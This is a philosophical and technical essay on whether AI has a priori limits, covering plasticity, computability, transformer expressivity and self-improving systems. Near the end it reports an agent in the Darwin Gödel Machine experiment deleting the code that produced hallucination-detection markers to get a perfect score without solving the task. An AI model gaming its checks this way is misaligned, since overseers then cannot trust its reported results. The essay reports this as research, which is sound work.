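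Some later chips do learn as they run. Intel's Loihi, announced in 2017, adjusts the strength of its connections according to rules its users choose. In 2020 Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland reported that a network on Loihi had learned to recognise ten chemicals from one sample of each. They had modelled the network on the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain Freeman had studied in rabbits. IBM's 2023 NorthPole chip, however, only runs networks trained elsewhere.

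The Loihi chip is the example Malabou needed in 2017, but it adds little to the argument. An ordinary computer can apply the same learning rules, though it may take more time and electricity. Malabou was right to reverse her view, and neither chip was needed to show it. Computers could already learn from experience in 2004, when she wrote that plasticity set brains apart from them.

Malabou went too far, however, when she inferred that brains and computers have the same structure. The homeostat and the human brain both reorganise themselves after a disturbance but have little else in common. Brains also grow new connections, while most artificial networks only change the strength of the ones they have. In her postscript, Malabou retreats from the comparison, writing that the more closely machines imitate the brain, the clearer their difference from it becomes, because they calculate so much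 faster.

### Four kinds of change

People who call intelligence plastic may have any of four changes in mind.

The most familiar kind of plasticity is learning within a fixed design. A network that learns to recognise a new face adjusts its connections, but it keeps the same procedure for adjusting them and the same number of units. A sea slug that gets used to being touched changes in much the same way.

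A system may also rewrite its own program, as some early computers did. EDSAC, which began work in Cambridge in 1949, could go through a list of numbers by altering one of its own instructions after each number so that the instruction pointed to the next. A program might also replace its whole method. For example, a route planner could use last month's journeys to test several ways of searching a map, then replace its current search code with the fastest.

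Moving a program to new hardware changes the material it runs on but not the program itself. A trained network copied from one make of chip to another should give nearly the same answers, perhaps faster or with less electricity.

An intelligence can also revise its aims, or the standards by which it judges its own thinking. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. A computer checked far more cases than a person could, and mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof. Most eventually accepted it, and in doing so changed their idea of what a proof could be.

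Each of these changes can happen without the others. EDSAC altered its instructions without learning anything, and the mathematicians changed their standards with the brains they already had.

Malabou's reversal requires only that computers can learn, which she had thought brains could do and computers could not. Kurzweil's forecast and Malabou's remark that machines will become "their own authors" are both about rewriting programs. In Piaget's theory, children change the patterns through which they take in the world, but always by the same balancing process, so the theory is compatible with a design in which that process is fixed. Dewey's account requires that people can revise their aims. Malabou's claim that intelligence consists only in its transformations also requires that aims can change, because an intelligence that always had the same goal would have something permanent about it.

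### Minds in other materials

The idea that a mind could run on different hardware owes much to Putnam, who had earlier objected to Lucas's argument. In a 1967 paper he attacked the theory that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. If it were, an octopus in pain would have to be in the same physical state as a person in pain, although their nervous systems are very different. Putnam thought it more likely that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes, such as injury, and its effects, such as making the animal pull away. On this view, physically different systems can have the same mental state, much as coins, notes and bank records can all be money. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

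Substrate independence is the stronger claim that the material makes no difference as long as it has the right organisation. Putnam once remarked that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter, but cheese probably can't be organised like a brain. Multiple realizability implies only that some materials other than brain tissue would work, and finding out which ones is an engineering problem.

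William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that arguments like Putnam's depend on comparing a vague description of the mind with a very detailed description of the brain. If "pain" is loose enough to cover both people and octopuses, an equally loose description of their nervous systems might cover both too. They pointed out that neuroscientists regularly match brain areas across species. Lawrence Shapiro objected that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two ways of making a corkscrew in any interesting sense, because the choice of metal doesn't affect how they work. The same might be true of a brain and an exact silicon copy. Neither objection is a reason to think the copy would perform worse.

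Putnam had given up part of his theory by 1988. He still thought that minds could be made of different materials, but he no longer thought that a mental state was a state of some program. Two creatures might both believe that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood and yet run entirely different programs. This makes minds less tied to one form than he first thought.

John Searle objected that a program could simulate understanding without producing any, just as a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. He may be right, but a simulated calculator still gives correct answers, so his objection does not show a limit on performance.

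The material does affect performance through speed. Suppose all eight billion people on Earth acted as a computer, each doing one simple operation a second with pencil and paper. At the mid-range estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a brain, they would need about 35 hours to do one second of its work, which is too slow for a task like catching a ball.

Faster hardware removes some practical limits. But if what a mind can do in principle depends only on its program, moving the program to another material doesn't change that.

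### Negarestani and thought that remakes itself

The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes a more ambitious claim in an essay for e-flux, describing philosophy as a program for making a new form of intelligence, one that works out what it could become "in any form or material configuration". Following Wilfrid Sellars's reading of Plato, he compares this to a craft. A craft has recipes for what someone should do, in given circumstances, to make a certain thing. A mind can be both the maker and the material, because it can apply such recipes to itself.

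Negarestani's argument requires that minds be able to move to new materials and also to revise their own standards and ways of understanding. Kant held that human minds bring certain forms, such as space, time and cause, to everything they experience. Negarestani agrees that a mind gives structure to its world but denies that the structure is permanent.

Negarestani explained this in 2018 at the launch of his book *Intelligence and Spirit*, in a conversation that he and Mackay later expanded for publication. He said that the mind is an "ongoing project", and that both the list of its abilities and the limits of what it can know are open to revision. He objected to judging AI by human tastes, and asked why an artificial general intelligence would want to make coffee that people like. In the e-flux essay he proposed testing instead whether an intelligence can form the idea of something better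 than itself and try to bring it about.

Physics gives some support to the modest claim that some limits on thought can be overcome. Nobody can picture four-dimensional curved space-time, but physicists can describe it mathematically and calculate how planets and light move through it. They got past a limit on what people can imagine without acquiring a new kind of imagination. It doesn't follow that every limit on thought can be overcome this way.

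Negarestani writes that thought has to discover the constraints that its biology and history place on it, so that it can overcome them or build on them. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether some constraints are permanent. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a largely admiring review of his book, lists the book's treatment of undecidability among its blind spots. This is a serious gap, because the book treats language as a form of computation, and undecidability is the best-established limit on computation.

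He also proposes a limit of his own. In the conversation with Mackay, he said that just accumulating learning algorithms cannot give a system objective standards or an orderly way of revising its beliefs, and that what matters is how the algorithms are combined. He may be right, but this is a claim about what learning can produce, and he doesn't prove it. It is odd to hold it alongside the view that the limits of thought are open to revision.

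### From plasticity to the absence of limits

Neither Malabou nor Negarestani sets out a formal argument that AI has no a priori limits. The closest Malabou comes is to say that there is no point in looking for reassurance in whole fields of human inventiveness that machines supposedly cannot enter. But their ideas suggest an argument like this:

1. An a priori limit on AI says that nothing that fits a certain description can do a certain task.
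2. Intelligence has no fixed form, so an AI can change whatever form it has.
3. So, whatever the description is, an AI can change until it no longer fits.
4. So no a priori limit holds for every possible AI.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a thing can keep changing for ever and always stay within certain bounds. Ashby's homeostat was not fixed in one arrangement, but it could take at most 390,625 arrangements. English has changed so much in a thousand years that most speakers can't read *Beowulf*, yet it could never have had an everyday word that takes a century to pronounce. Even if, for every form an AI has, there is another it can take, it doesn't follow that an AI can take every form. In defining plasticity, Malabou herself denies that it is infinite.

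A change to a system overcomes a proven limit only if it removes something the proof depends on. In Hofstadter's toy system, applying the four rules for longer will never produce MU, but adding the right fifth rule produces it at once, because the proof that MU can't be produced depends on there being no such rule.

Some proofs don't depend on any property that an AI could remove. For example, the proof that no finite binary numeral has a square of exactly 2 applies to every reasoner, so an AI could fall outside its scope only by ceasing to reason.

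Another problem with step 4 is that an AI that no longer fits the description may still be unable to do the task. For example, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to a machine that contradicts itself. If a machine became inconsistent in this way, it could print its own Gödel sentence, but it might also print the negation, and it would be worse at arithmetic than before.

Self-change also adds less to the argument than it seems to. An a priori limit is supposed to hold for every possible AI, including any that engineers could build from scratch. If an AI could escape the limit by turning itself into a different kind of machine, a machine that was of that kind from the start would escape it too. Self-change may be the quickest or even the only practical way to produce such a machine, but it doesn't make any new kind of machine possible.

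Plasticity is still a good reply to arguments that mistake one design for all of AI. It works against Dreyfus, whose argument about explicit rules doesn't cover networks that learn from examples. It is much harder to use against a theorem about all Turing machines, because a Turing machine that rewrites its program is still a Turing machine.

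## Whether a system that changes itself escapes a proven limit

Many proven limits apply to classes much narrower than all Turing machines, such as networks with a certain number of layers. Changing a system's design can remove such a limit. AI researchers have removed limits this way at least twice, with early neural networks and with language models.

### Perceptrons and parity

In the simplest kind of perceptron, a single output unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It cannot, for example, determine whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a task called parity.

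A threshold unit with two inputs, weighted a and b, answers 1 when the weights of the inputs that are 1 add up to more than its threshold t. To answer 1 when exactly one input is 1, it needs a and b each to be greater than t. To answer 0 when both inputs are 0, it needs t to be at least 0. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit answers 1 when both inputs are 1, and the correct answer is 0. Training can't fix this, because no weights give the correct answer in every case.

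Minsky and Papert proved a more general result in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They allowed an extra stage of fixed detectors before the weighted sum, each receiving some or all of the inputs. Such a system can compute parity only if at least one detector receives every input, however many detectors it has.

A hidden layer, a layer of adjustable units between the inputs and the output, removes the limit. A network with n inputs can use n hidden units. The first switches on if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, and keeps alternating. Three inputs of 1 give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, which means even.

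Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but guessed that studying them would be "sterile". Nobody at the time had a good way to train hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for doing so, backpropagation, and used it to train small networks on parity. The theorem about perceptrons is still true, but the guess about deeper networks was wrong. A year before the book came out, Papert had criticised Dreyfus for judging all computers by the machines of the 1950s.

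The perceptron could already change itself by learning, and that wasn't enough. It needed a new layer.

### Transformers and written steps

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text collect information from other positions at the same time. A model that has to answer immediately therefore has the same number of successive steps for a ten-word question as for a ten-thousand-word one.

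To find out what this rules out, researchers compare transformers with circuits of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is its longest chain of gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results using two classes of problems:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
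- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1.

Parity belongs to TC⁰ but not to AC⁰. TC⁰ circuits can compute it because their majority gates can do the counting that the hidden units did in the network above. AC⁰ circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates, and Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that these gates cannot compute parity at a fixed depth unless there are an enormous number of them.

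A transformer that answers immediately and rounds its numbers to the same number of digits however long the text is can solve only problems in AC⁰, so it cannot compute parity for long enough inputs. If the number of digits grows slowly with the length of the text, the limit rises to TC⁰, which includes parity.

The model can also get past the limit by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back before it answers. For the input 1011, it could write "odd, odd, even, odd", the parity after each digit. Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next digit, so a single pass through the layers can easily compute it. The model's weights stay the same, but it gets another pass for every word it writes.

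Some problems probably require a transformer to write out intermediate steps, even if it can use more digits. One example is working out the final order of five cups after someone rearranges them n times. Following the moves one by one is easy but takes n steps. A circuit of fixed depth can combine the moves for four cups or fewer, but most experts think no circuit in TC⁰ can do so for five. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes T steps can do anything a circuit with T gates can do, including solve the five-cup problem, even with heavily rounded numbers.

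They also trained transformers on rearrangements of this kind and on two other tasks that seem to require long chains of steps. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few layers, while those that answered immediately needed many more or failed altogether.

How much computational power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how much it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out most of this relationship for slightly idealised transformers whose precision can grow with the length of the text.

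| Steps written for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (20 for a million words) | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, such as tracking five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

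The transformer in the last row has no tape, so it uses its own writing instead, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain. At each step, it records the symbol the Turing machine would write and the direction the machine would move. To read the current square, it adds up all the moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and takes the symbol written then.

The limits on models that answer immediately are partly conjecture. Nobody had proved by August 2026 that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so a shortcut for the five cups might still exist. Aaronson lowered his confidence in a similar conjecture, that P ≠ NP, from 97 to 95 per cent when AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, then raised it to 96 after they proved the result about the permanent.

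*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first limits on multi-layer language models that do not depend on an unproven conjecture. It also cites a test of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model from 2021, in which each additional operation in a chain of text-editing instructions cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a model that got each operation right 40 per cent of the time would produce the same pattern.

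Writing steps takes time, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that it would be practical to run a large model for as many steps as some problems in P require. But in principle, a transformer with unlimited steps can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so the only limits on what it can compute are those that apply to every computer.

### One larger program

A theorem about what fixed programs cannot do also applies to a program that rewrites itself, because a fixed program can produce the same outputs. Suppose a program p₀ reads an input, gives an output and then replaces itself with a new program p₁, which does the same with the next input, and so on. Another program, U, can store the text of the current version, run it, and save whatever replacement it produces. U exists because Turing's universal machine can run any program from its text. U's own instructions never change, yet its outputs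 are exactly those of the self-rewriting program.

For example, a program might double every number it receives and, after every tenth input, rewrite its instruction to increase the multiplier by one. By the thirty-seventh input it has rewritten itself three times and multiplies by 5, so if that input is 7, it outputs 35. A fixed program can produce the same outputs by counting its inputs and calculating the multiplier from the count.

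The argument still holds if the program rewrites the method it uses to rewrite itself, because U runs whatever the current version contains. It also covers learning, new code, new hardware and new aims, provided that a computer could work out each change from what came before.

The whole system U may still do far more than its first version p₀ could have done alone, because U includes every later version. But if no program can do something, neither can a series of programs in which each writes the next.

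### A machine that keeps adding its Gödel sentence

Lucas's critics suggested a machine that adds its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, and Lucas replied that this only makes a new machine with another Gödel sentence. The machine could automate the process. Let F₀ be Peano's axioms, and let F₁ be F₀ together with its consistency sentence, Con(F₀). F₂ adds Con(F₁), and so on for ever. (Con(F) works as well as the Gödel sentence here, because each implies the other.)

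One program can list the theorems of all these systems by dividing its time among them. Together they form a single formal system, F_ω, whose axioms are Peano's plus the infinite list of consistency sentences. F_ω has its own consistency sentence, and none of the numbered systems proves it. If F₇ proved it, for instance, F₇ would also prove its own consistency, because F_ω contains F₇. By the second incompleteness theorem, F₇ would then be inconsistent.

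The machine can also add Con(F_ω), which gives F_ω₊₁, and continue from there. Mathematicians use numbers called ordinals to label stages that come after an infinite sequence of earlier ones. In 1939 Turing asked how far this process could go, and called the resulting hierarchies ordinal logics. He hoped to confine the need for intuition in mathematics to a single kind of step, recognizing that a label stands for an ordinal, and to make every other step routine.

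Turing proved that every true statement saying that all whole numbers pass some test a computer can carry out has a proof somewhere in the hierarchy. Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes is a statement of this kind. The proof appears "at a surprisingly low level", as Feferman notes in his review of Penrose. For suitable labels, F_ω₊₁ is high enough.

This looks like a way round Gödel's theorem, but it depends on a trick in the labelling. Here is how it works for Goldbach's conjecture:

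1. Write a program E that lists systems to combine. At step n, E checks another even number.
2. If every even number so far is the sum of two primes, E lists the ordinary system Fₙ.
3. If E ever finds an exception, it instead lists the combined system itself, together with the sentence that the combined system is consistent. (E can refer to its own text, so it can describe the system that it is building.)
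4. If the conjecture is true, E never finds an exception, and the combined system is just F_ω.
5. If the conjecture is false, the combined system contains a sentence expressing its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
6. Now add the axiom that the combined system is consistent. The new system proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines, because an exception would make the combined system inconsistent, and the axiom rules that out.

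The proof is useless to anyone who doubts the conjecture, because it depends on the new axiom, which is true only if the conjecture is. The same method also "proves" any false statement of this kind, because the combined system is then inconsistent and proves everything. So the machine has to identify which labels are safe, which it can do only if it has already determined which statements are true.

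Turing had hoped to cover more complicated statements, such as the claim that there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by two. In 1962, Feferman proved that adding consistency sentences does not make all true statements of this kind provable. He also found that adding a stronger type of axiom makes every truth of arithmetic provable, though the difficulty of choosing labels remains. At each stage, he added an axiom for every property that F can describe, stating that any number F proves to have the property really has it.

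No algorithm can pick only safe labels and still pick enough of them to reach every true statement of Goldbach's kind. Such an algorithm could list all the programs that never stop, which the halting theorem rules out. Penrose wrote that nobody can lay down such a procedure beforehand, and Feferman agreed on this point.

A machine that automatically adds an axiom asserting its own consistency can also make its system inconsistent. Feferman gives the example of Peano's axioms together with the false statement that they are inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this combined system is consistent. But if a machine using it adds an axiom saying that the whole system is consistent, the new axiom implies that Peano's axioms are consistent, which contradicts the false statement already in the system.

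### Changing answers, outside input and new physics

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied another possible way around the limit in 1965. They considered machines that may change their answer any finite number of times, with only the last answer counting. One example is the self-correcting machine that first answers that a program will run forever, then changes its answer if the program stops. Its last answer is right in every case of the halting problem, and it changes each answer at most once.

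These machines are ordinary Turing machines, so the argument about one larger program still applies to them. Only the definition of answering a question has changed.

The busy beaver numbers show the problem with not knowing when an answer is final. A trial-and-error machine can find S(5) by running all the five-state machines side by side and reporting the longest run that has stopped so far. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the record-holding machine in 1989, but for more than thirty years nobody could be sure whether another machine would beat it.

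Even though it can change its answers, no trial-and-error machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program stops on every possible input. However many inputs the machine has tried, the next one might make the program run for ever. For some programs, the machine will either settle on the wrong answer or keep changing its answer for ever.

A second possibility is unpredictable input from the world, such as coin tosses. A machine that prints the results of fair tosses forever will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could print, so in one sense it does something no Turing machine can. But it can't control which sequence it gets.

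In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that random coin tosses do not help a machine solve a particular uncomputable problem. Suppose a machine that tosses a fair coin could answer every question in some class correctly with probability above one half. An ordinary computer could follow all the possible sequences of tosses and give an answer as soon as sequences making up more than half the probability agreed on it. The ordinary computer could therefore answer the same questions, though it might take far longer, so the class is computable without the coin.

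Besides noise, a machine can receive new facts and suggested axioms from people. A copy of the machine without this input couldn't reproduce its behaviour. This makes it harder to build the kind of opponent that Legg used to defeat predictors, since the opponent has to simulate the predictor. But if a computer could in principle simulate the people and every other source of input, then the machine and its surroundings form one larger program, which can't solve the halting problem. The machine may still learn a great deal that it could not have worked out alone.

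The third possibility is physics of the sort Penrose hoped for, which no computer can simulate. A machine that built such physics into itself would escape the halting theorem, because it would no longer be equivalent to any Turing machine. But it could not solve the new halting problem for machines that use the same physics.

It would also be hard to know that a system had escaped the limit. Suppose someone builds a box that is meant to tell whether any program stops. If the box says that a program stops, its owner may be able to confirm this by waiting. If it says that a program runs forever, waiting can disprove the answer but can't confirm it. An ordinary computer with a stored list of the box's answers so far could also have given the same ones. To know that the box works, its owner would need a well-tested theory of how it works as well as a record of successes.

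### Changes that need a proof

A program can still improve itself within the limits that apply to all computers. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for such a program, called the Gödel machine. One part of it works on its tasks while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its surroundings, its current code and the reward it is meant to maximise. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will earn more reward than keeping the current code and continuing to search.

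For example, the system might find a faster way to sort records. Before switching, it would have to prove that the new method gives results at least as good, and that the time saved is worth more than the chance of finding something even better by waiting. Because the proof must account for the alternatives, Schmidhuber could show that each change is optimal, given the axioms. The system can also change the part of itself that searches for proofs.

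Schmidhuber recognised that, because of Gödel's theorem, some improvements may have no proof in the machine's system, so the machine will never make them. In practice, it is also usually hopeless to prove that a change to a large program will be useful in a messy world, and the axioms may describe that world wrongly. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself on realistic tasks.

A further problem comes up when a machine replaces itself with a successor that will make its own decisions. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system F can prove "if F proves A, then A is true", then F can already prove A. So F can't prove that it is reliable about any statement it can't already prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1.

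In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a consequence of Löb's theorem for self-modifying AI. Suppose a machine acts only after proving in a formal system F that the action is safe, and it is evaluating a successor that would follow the same rule. To approve the successor without checking each of its future decisions, the machine must prove that any action F proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe itself. It therefore can't approve even an exact copy of itself this way.

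A machine can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. If "safe" means that a certain harm never happens, a machine that uses F₁₀ can trust a successor that uses F₉, because F₁₀ includes the axiom that F₉ is consistent. If F₉ proved that a harmful action was safe, the harm would eventually happen and F₉ could prove that it had, so F₉ would contradict itself. But that successor can trust only one that uses F₈, and after ten replacements only Peano's axioms are left. Each replacement can prove less than the one before, although the replacements were supposed to make the machine more capable.

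Löb's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successors, but it doesn't limit how capable they can be. A machine that accepts evidence weaker than proof can avoid the obstacle. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, roughly speaking, learns to trust its own later estimates. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, but it shows that a computable reasoner can have some well-founded confidence in its future self.

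People have never had such proofs about themselves or their students. Teachers judge students by their work, and an AI system could judge a possible successor the same way.

### Certifying general intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no AI system can check whether it, or a successor, is generally intelligent. It concludes that schemes for repeated self-improvement that depend on such a check are "ill-posed". The paper defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of encountering each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Given these, a system must meet nine conditions to count as AGI, including competence on most tasks, the ability to learn new ones quickly, and good estimates of its own chances of success.

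Majumdar assumes that whether a system counts as an AGI depends only on its behaviour. He applies Rice's theorem, which is about sorting programs by what they compute, and infers that no algorithm can tell for every system whether it is an AGI.

Rice's theorem covers programs with no time limit. Its proof needs a program that runs some other program P to the end, however long that takes, before starting its own task. A system that must finish each task within an hour cannot do this, so the proof does not apply to it. Anyone can find out whether P stops within an hour by running it for an hour.

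Suppose there are a thousand tasks with a limit of one hour each. A checker can run the system on all of them and calculate its score in at most a thousand hours. If the system makes random choices, the checker can work through the possibilities, however slowly. Even with infinitely many tasks, the checker can try enough of the likely ones to leave out only a millionth of the total probability, for example. If it can calculate the probabilities, it can then calculate the average score as accurately as needed. It might still be unable to decide whether a system passes when the average score is exactly the pass mark. Checking may take an extremely large amount of computation, but Majumdar's proof doesn't establish that it is impossible.

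Even without this gap, the theorem would rule out only a checker that judges every system correctly. A program that improves itself has to judge only the successor it is considering, and it can reject any successor it can't judge. A checker this cautious would miss some improvements, but it would never have to approve a bad one. The theorem would also apply to any checker that follows an algorithm, so if it seriously hindered self-improving machines, it would also seriously hinder engineers who test AI systems with software.

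Majumdar's point about definitions is stronger. A system that does well on one mix of tasks may do badly on another, so a claim that it is generally intelligent should specify the tasks. But Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix can disqualify a system, and the proof doesn't support this. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, the change used in the proof has to move more than 5 per cent of the probability onto tasks the system fails.

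Majumdar accepts that a system may improve on the tasks it can observe even if it cannot certify that it is an AGI. Most attempts at self-improvement require only improvement on observable tasks.

### Changes that only need a test

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent looks at records of its failures, suggests a change to its own code and makes it. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Later changes can start from any version in the archive, because even one that scores poorly may lead to a better one.

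After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its test problems from SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse. Many of the improvements also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model.

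The language model and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify never changed. The experiment therefore shows that a program can improve the code around a model, but it gives little evidence of how much a system could improve if it also retrained the model.

Later systems changed some of these fixed parts. Schmidhuber and colleagues noticed that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine, presented in October 2025, judges an agent by its descendants' results. In 2026 Zhang and others described what they call hyperagents, which can also change their own instructions for producing changes, and tried them on tasks outside programming too. A hyperagent is closer to the self-rewriting machine that Malabou had in mind, but the agent, its language model and its random choices still make up one larger program.

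Tests allow a machine to make useful changes that it could never prove useful, but bad changes can also pass them. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they asked their system to stop agents from inventing results for software tools they had never run. The test detected invented results by checking for certain markers in the agents' records. One agent deleted the code that produced the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. A proof would have prevented this only if somebody had first defined exactly what counts as inventing a result.

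## Arguments that no barrier exists

Some limits apply to every computer, however it is changed, but many philosophers and scientists think that none of them keeps machines below the human level. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in 2018 that there is "no obstacle in principle" to human-level AI. Rapaport, who quotes her, defends the weaker claim that nobody currently knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI should fail. He reasons that only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and no such argument is as widely accepted as the halting theorem.

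Rapaport's claim is hard to dispute, but it is only about what people know. In 1930 a logician could have said just as truthfully that nobody knew of a reason why Hilbert and Ackermann's general method for logic could not exist. Six years later Church and Turing proved that it doesn't. An argument that no barrier exists has to give a positive reason to think that human-level AI is possible.

### The brain as an existing example

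People are intelligent. If their intelligence comes from the physical workings of their brains, then at least one kind of physical system can be intelligent. That refutes the claim that matter cannot think, but it doesn't show that people could build such a system, because nobody designed the brain and nobody fully understands it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to close this gap in two ways. One is the emulation argument:

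1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour.
3. If they do, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
4. So there will be such AI within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

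Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so Searle's objection that a simulation might understand nothing doesn't affect the argument. He replied to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an AI doesn't have to be a computer, so engineers could try to build in whatever special processes the brain turns out to use. This reply leaves open what digital computers can do.

The main remaining way to reject the first premise is to claim that something non-physical affects the brain and that nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he saw little evidence for this stronger claim, though he didn't regard the matter as entirely settled. The first premise therefore depends on biology and physics, so the argument is not a priori.

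The second premise is a prediction about engineering. Markram's plan to simulate a whole human brain by 2023 failed. That is evidence against achieving such a simulation soon, but little evidence about what people could do in a few centuries.

Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He acknowledged that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed the point about luck in 2012. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had happened, just as they would if it were easy. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore good evidence that intelligence is possible, but much weaker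 evidence that people can produce it within centuries.

Chalmers admitted that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date". He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, reports that four scholars there have since discussed in *Nature* whether AGI has already arrived. She describes a Turing test from March 2025 in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The systems in this debate came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possible route to AI, so his conclusion could be true even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

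### Whether a computer can simulate a brain

Defenders of the argument usually extend it to computers by appealing to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The physicist David Deutsch proposed this principle in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) as a physical counterpart of the Church–Turing thesis. According to the principle, a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system perfectly, meaning that no experiment on the simulation's inputs and outputs could tell it apart from the original.

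An ordinary Turing machine fails this test under classical physics, because a rolling ball can be in a continuous range of positions and the machine can't represent them all exactly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which means roughly that only a finite number of its states can be told apart with certainty. He added that if physicists are right about the thermodynamics of black holes, everything that fits inside a surface of a given size has a finite-dimensional state space.

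A quantum computer can't solve the halting problem, because it computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. An ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities of a quantum computer's results to any desired accuracy, though it may take enormously longer.

Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible because nobody can model a complex system such as the brain, set out the argument they are opposing like this:

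1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time t is e^(−iHt/ħ) applied to its state at the start, where H, the Hamiltonian, is a mathematical description of the system's energy.
3. By the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate these changes as accurately as anyone likes.
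4. So there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

A brain is never isolated, because it exchanges heat and information with its surroundings. Deutsch allowed for this by treating the relevant surroundings as part of a larger system.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, and Deutsch said much the same in 1985. He had proved only that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, and he wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He saw "no a priori reason" why physical laws should respect the limits of algorithms. He was less careful and less accurate in a 2012 essay, quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, where he says that universality was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s.

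But the argument requires only that a computer can simulate brains, which is a much weaker claim than the full principle. Its opponents therefore have to say what happens in a brain that a computer couldn't simulate. Penrose had a proposal, but Landgrebe and Smith have none. They are materialists, and they say they don't claim that the behaviour of a complex system is uncomputable "once known".

Their second reply is that nobody could ever know enough to set up the simulation. Engineers would need the Hamiltonian and starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with whatever in the surroundings affects them. This is surely correct for an exact copy of a particular brain. But the molecules in a warm brain collide many billions of times a second, so their exact arrangement is lost almost at once, while the person's memories and opinions stay the same. Whatever makes people intelligent must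 survive these collisions, and a simulation could leave out any details that don't. Nobody knows how much detail would remain, or whether anyone could measure it.

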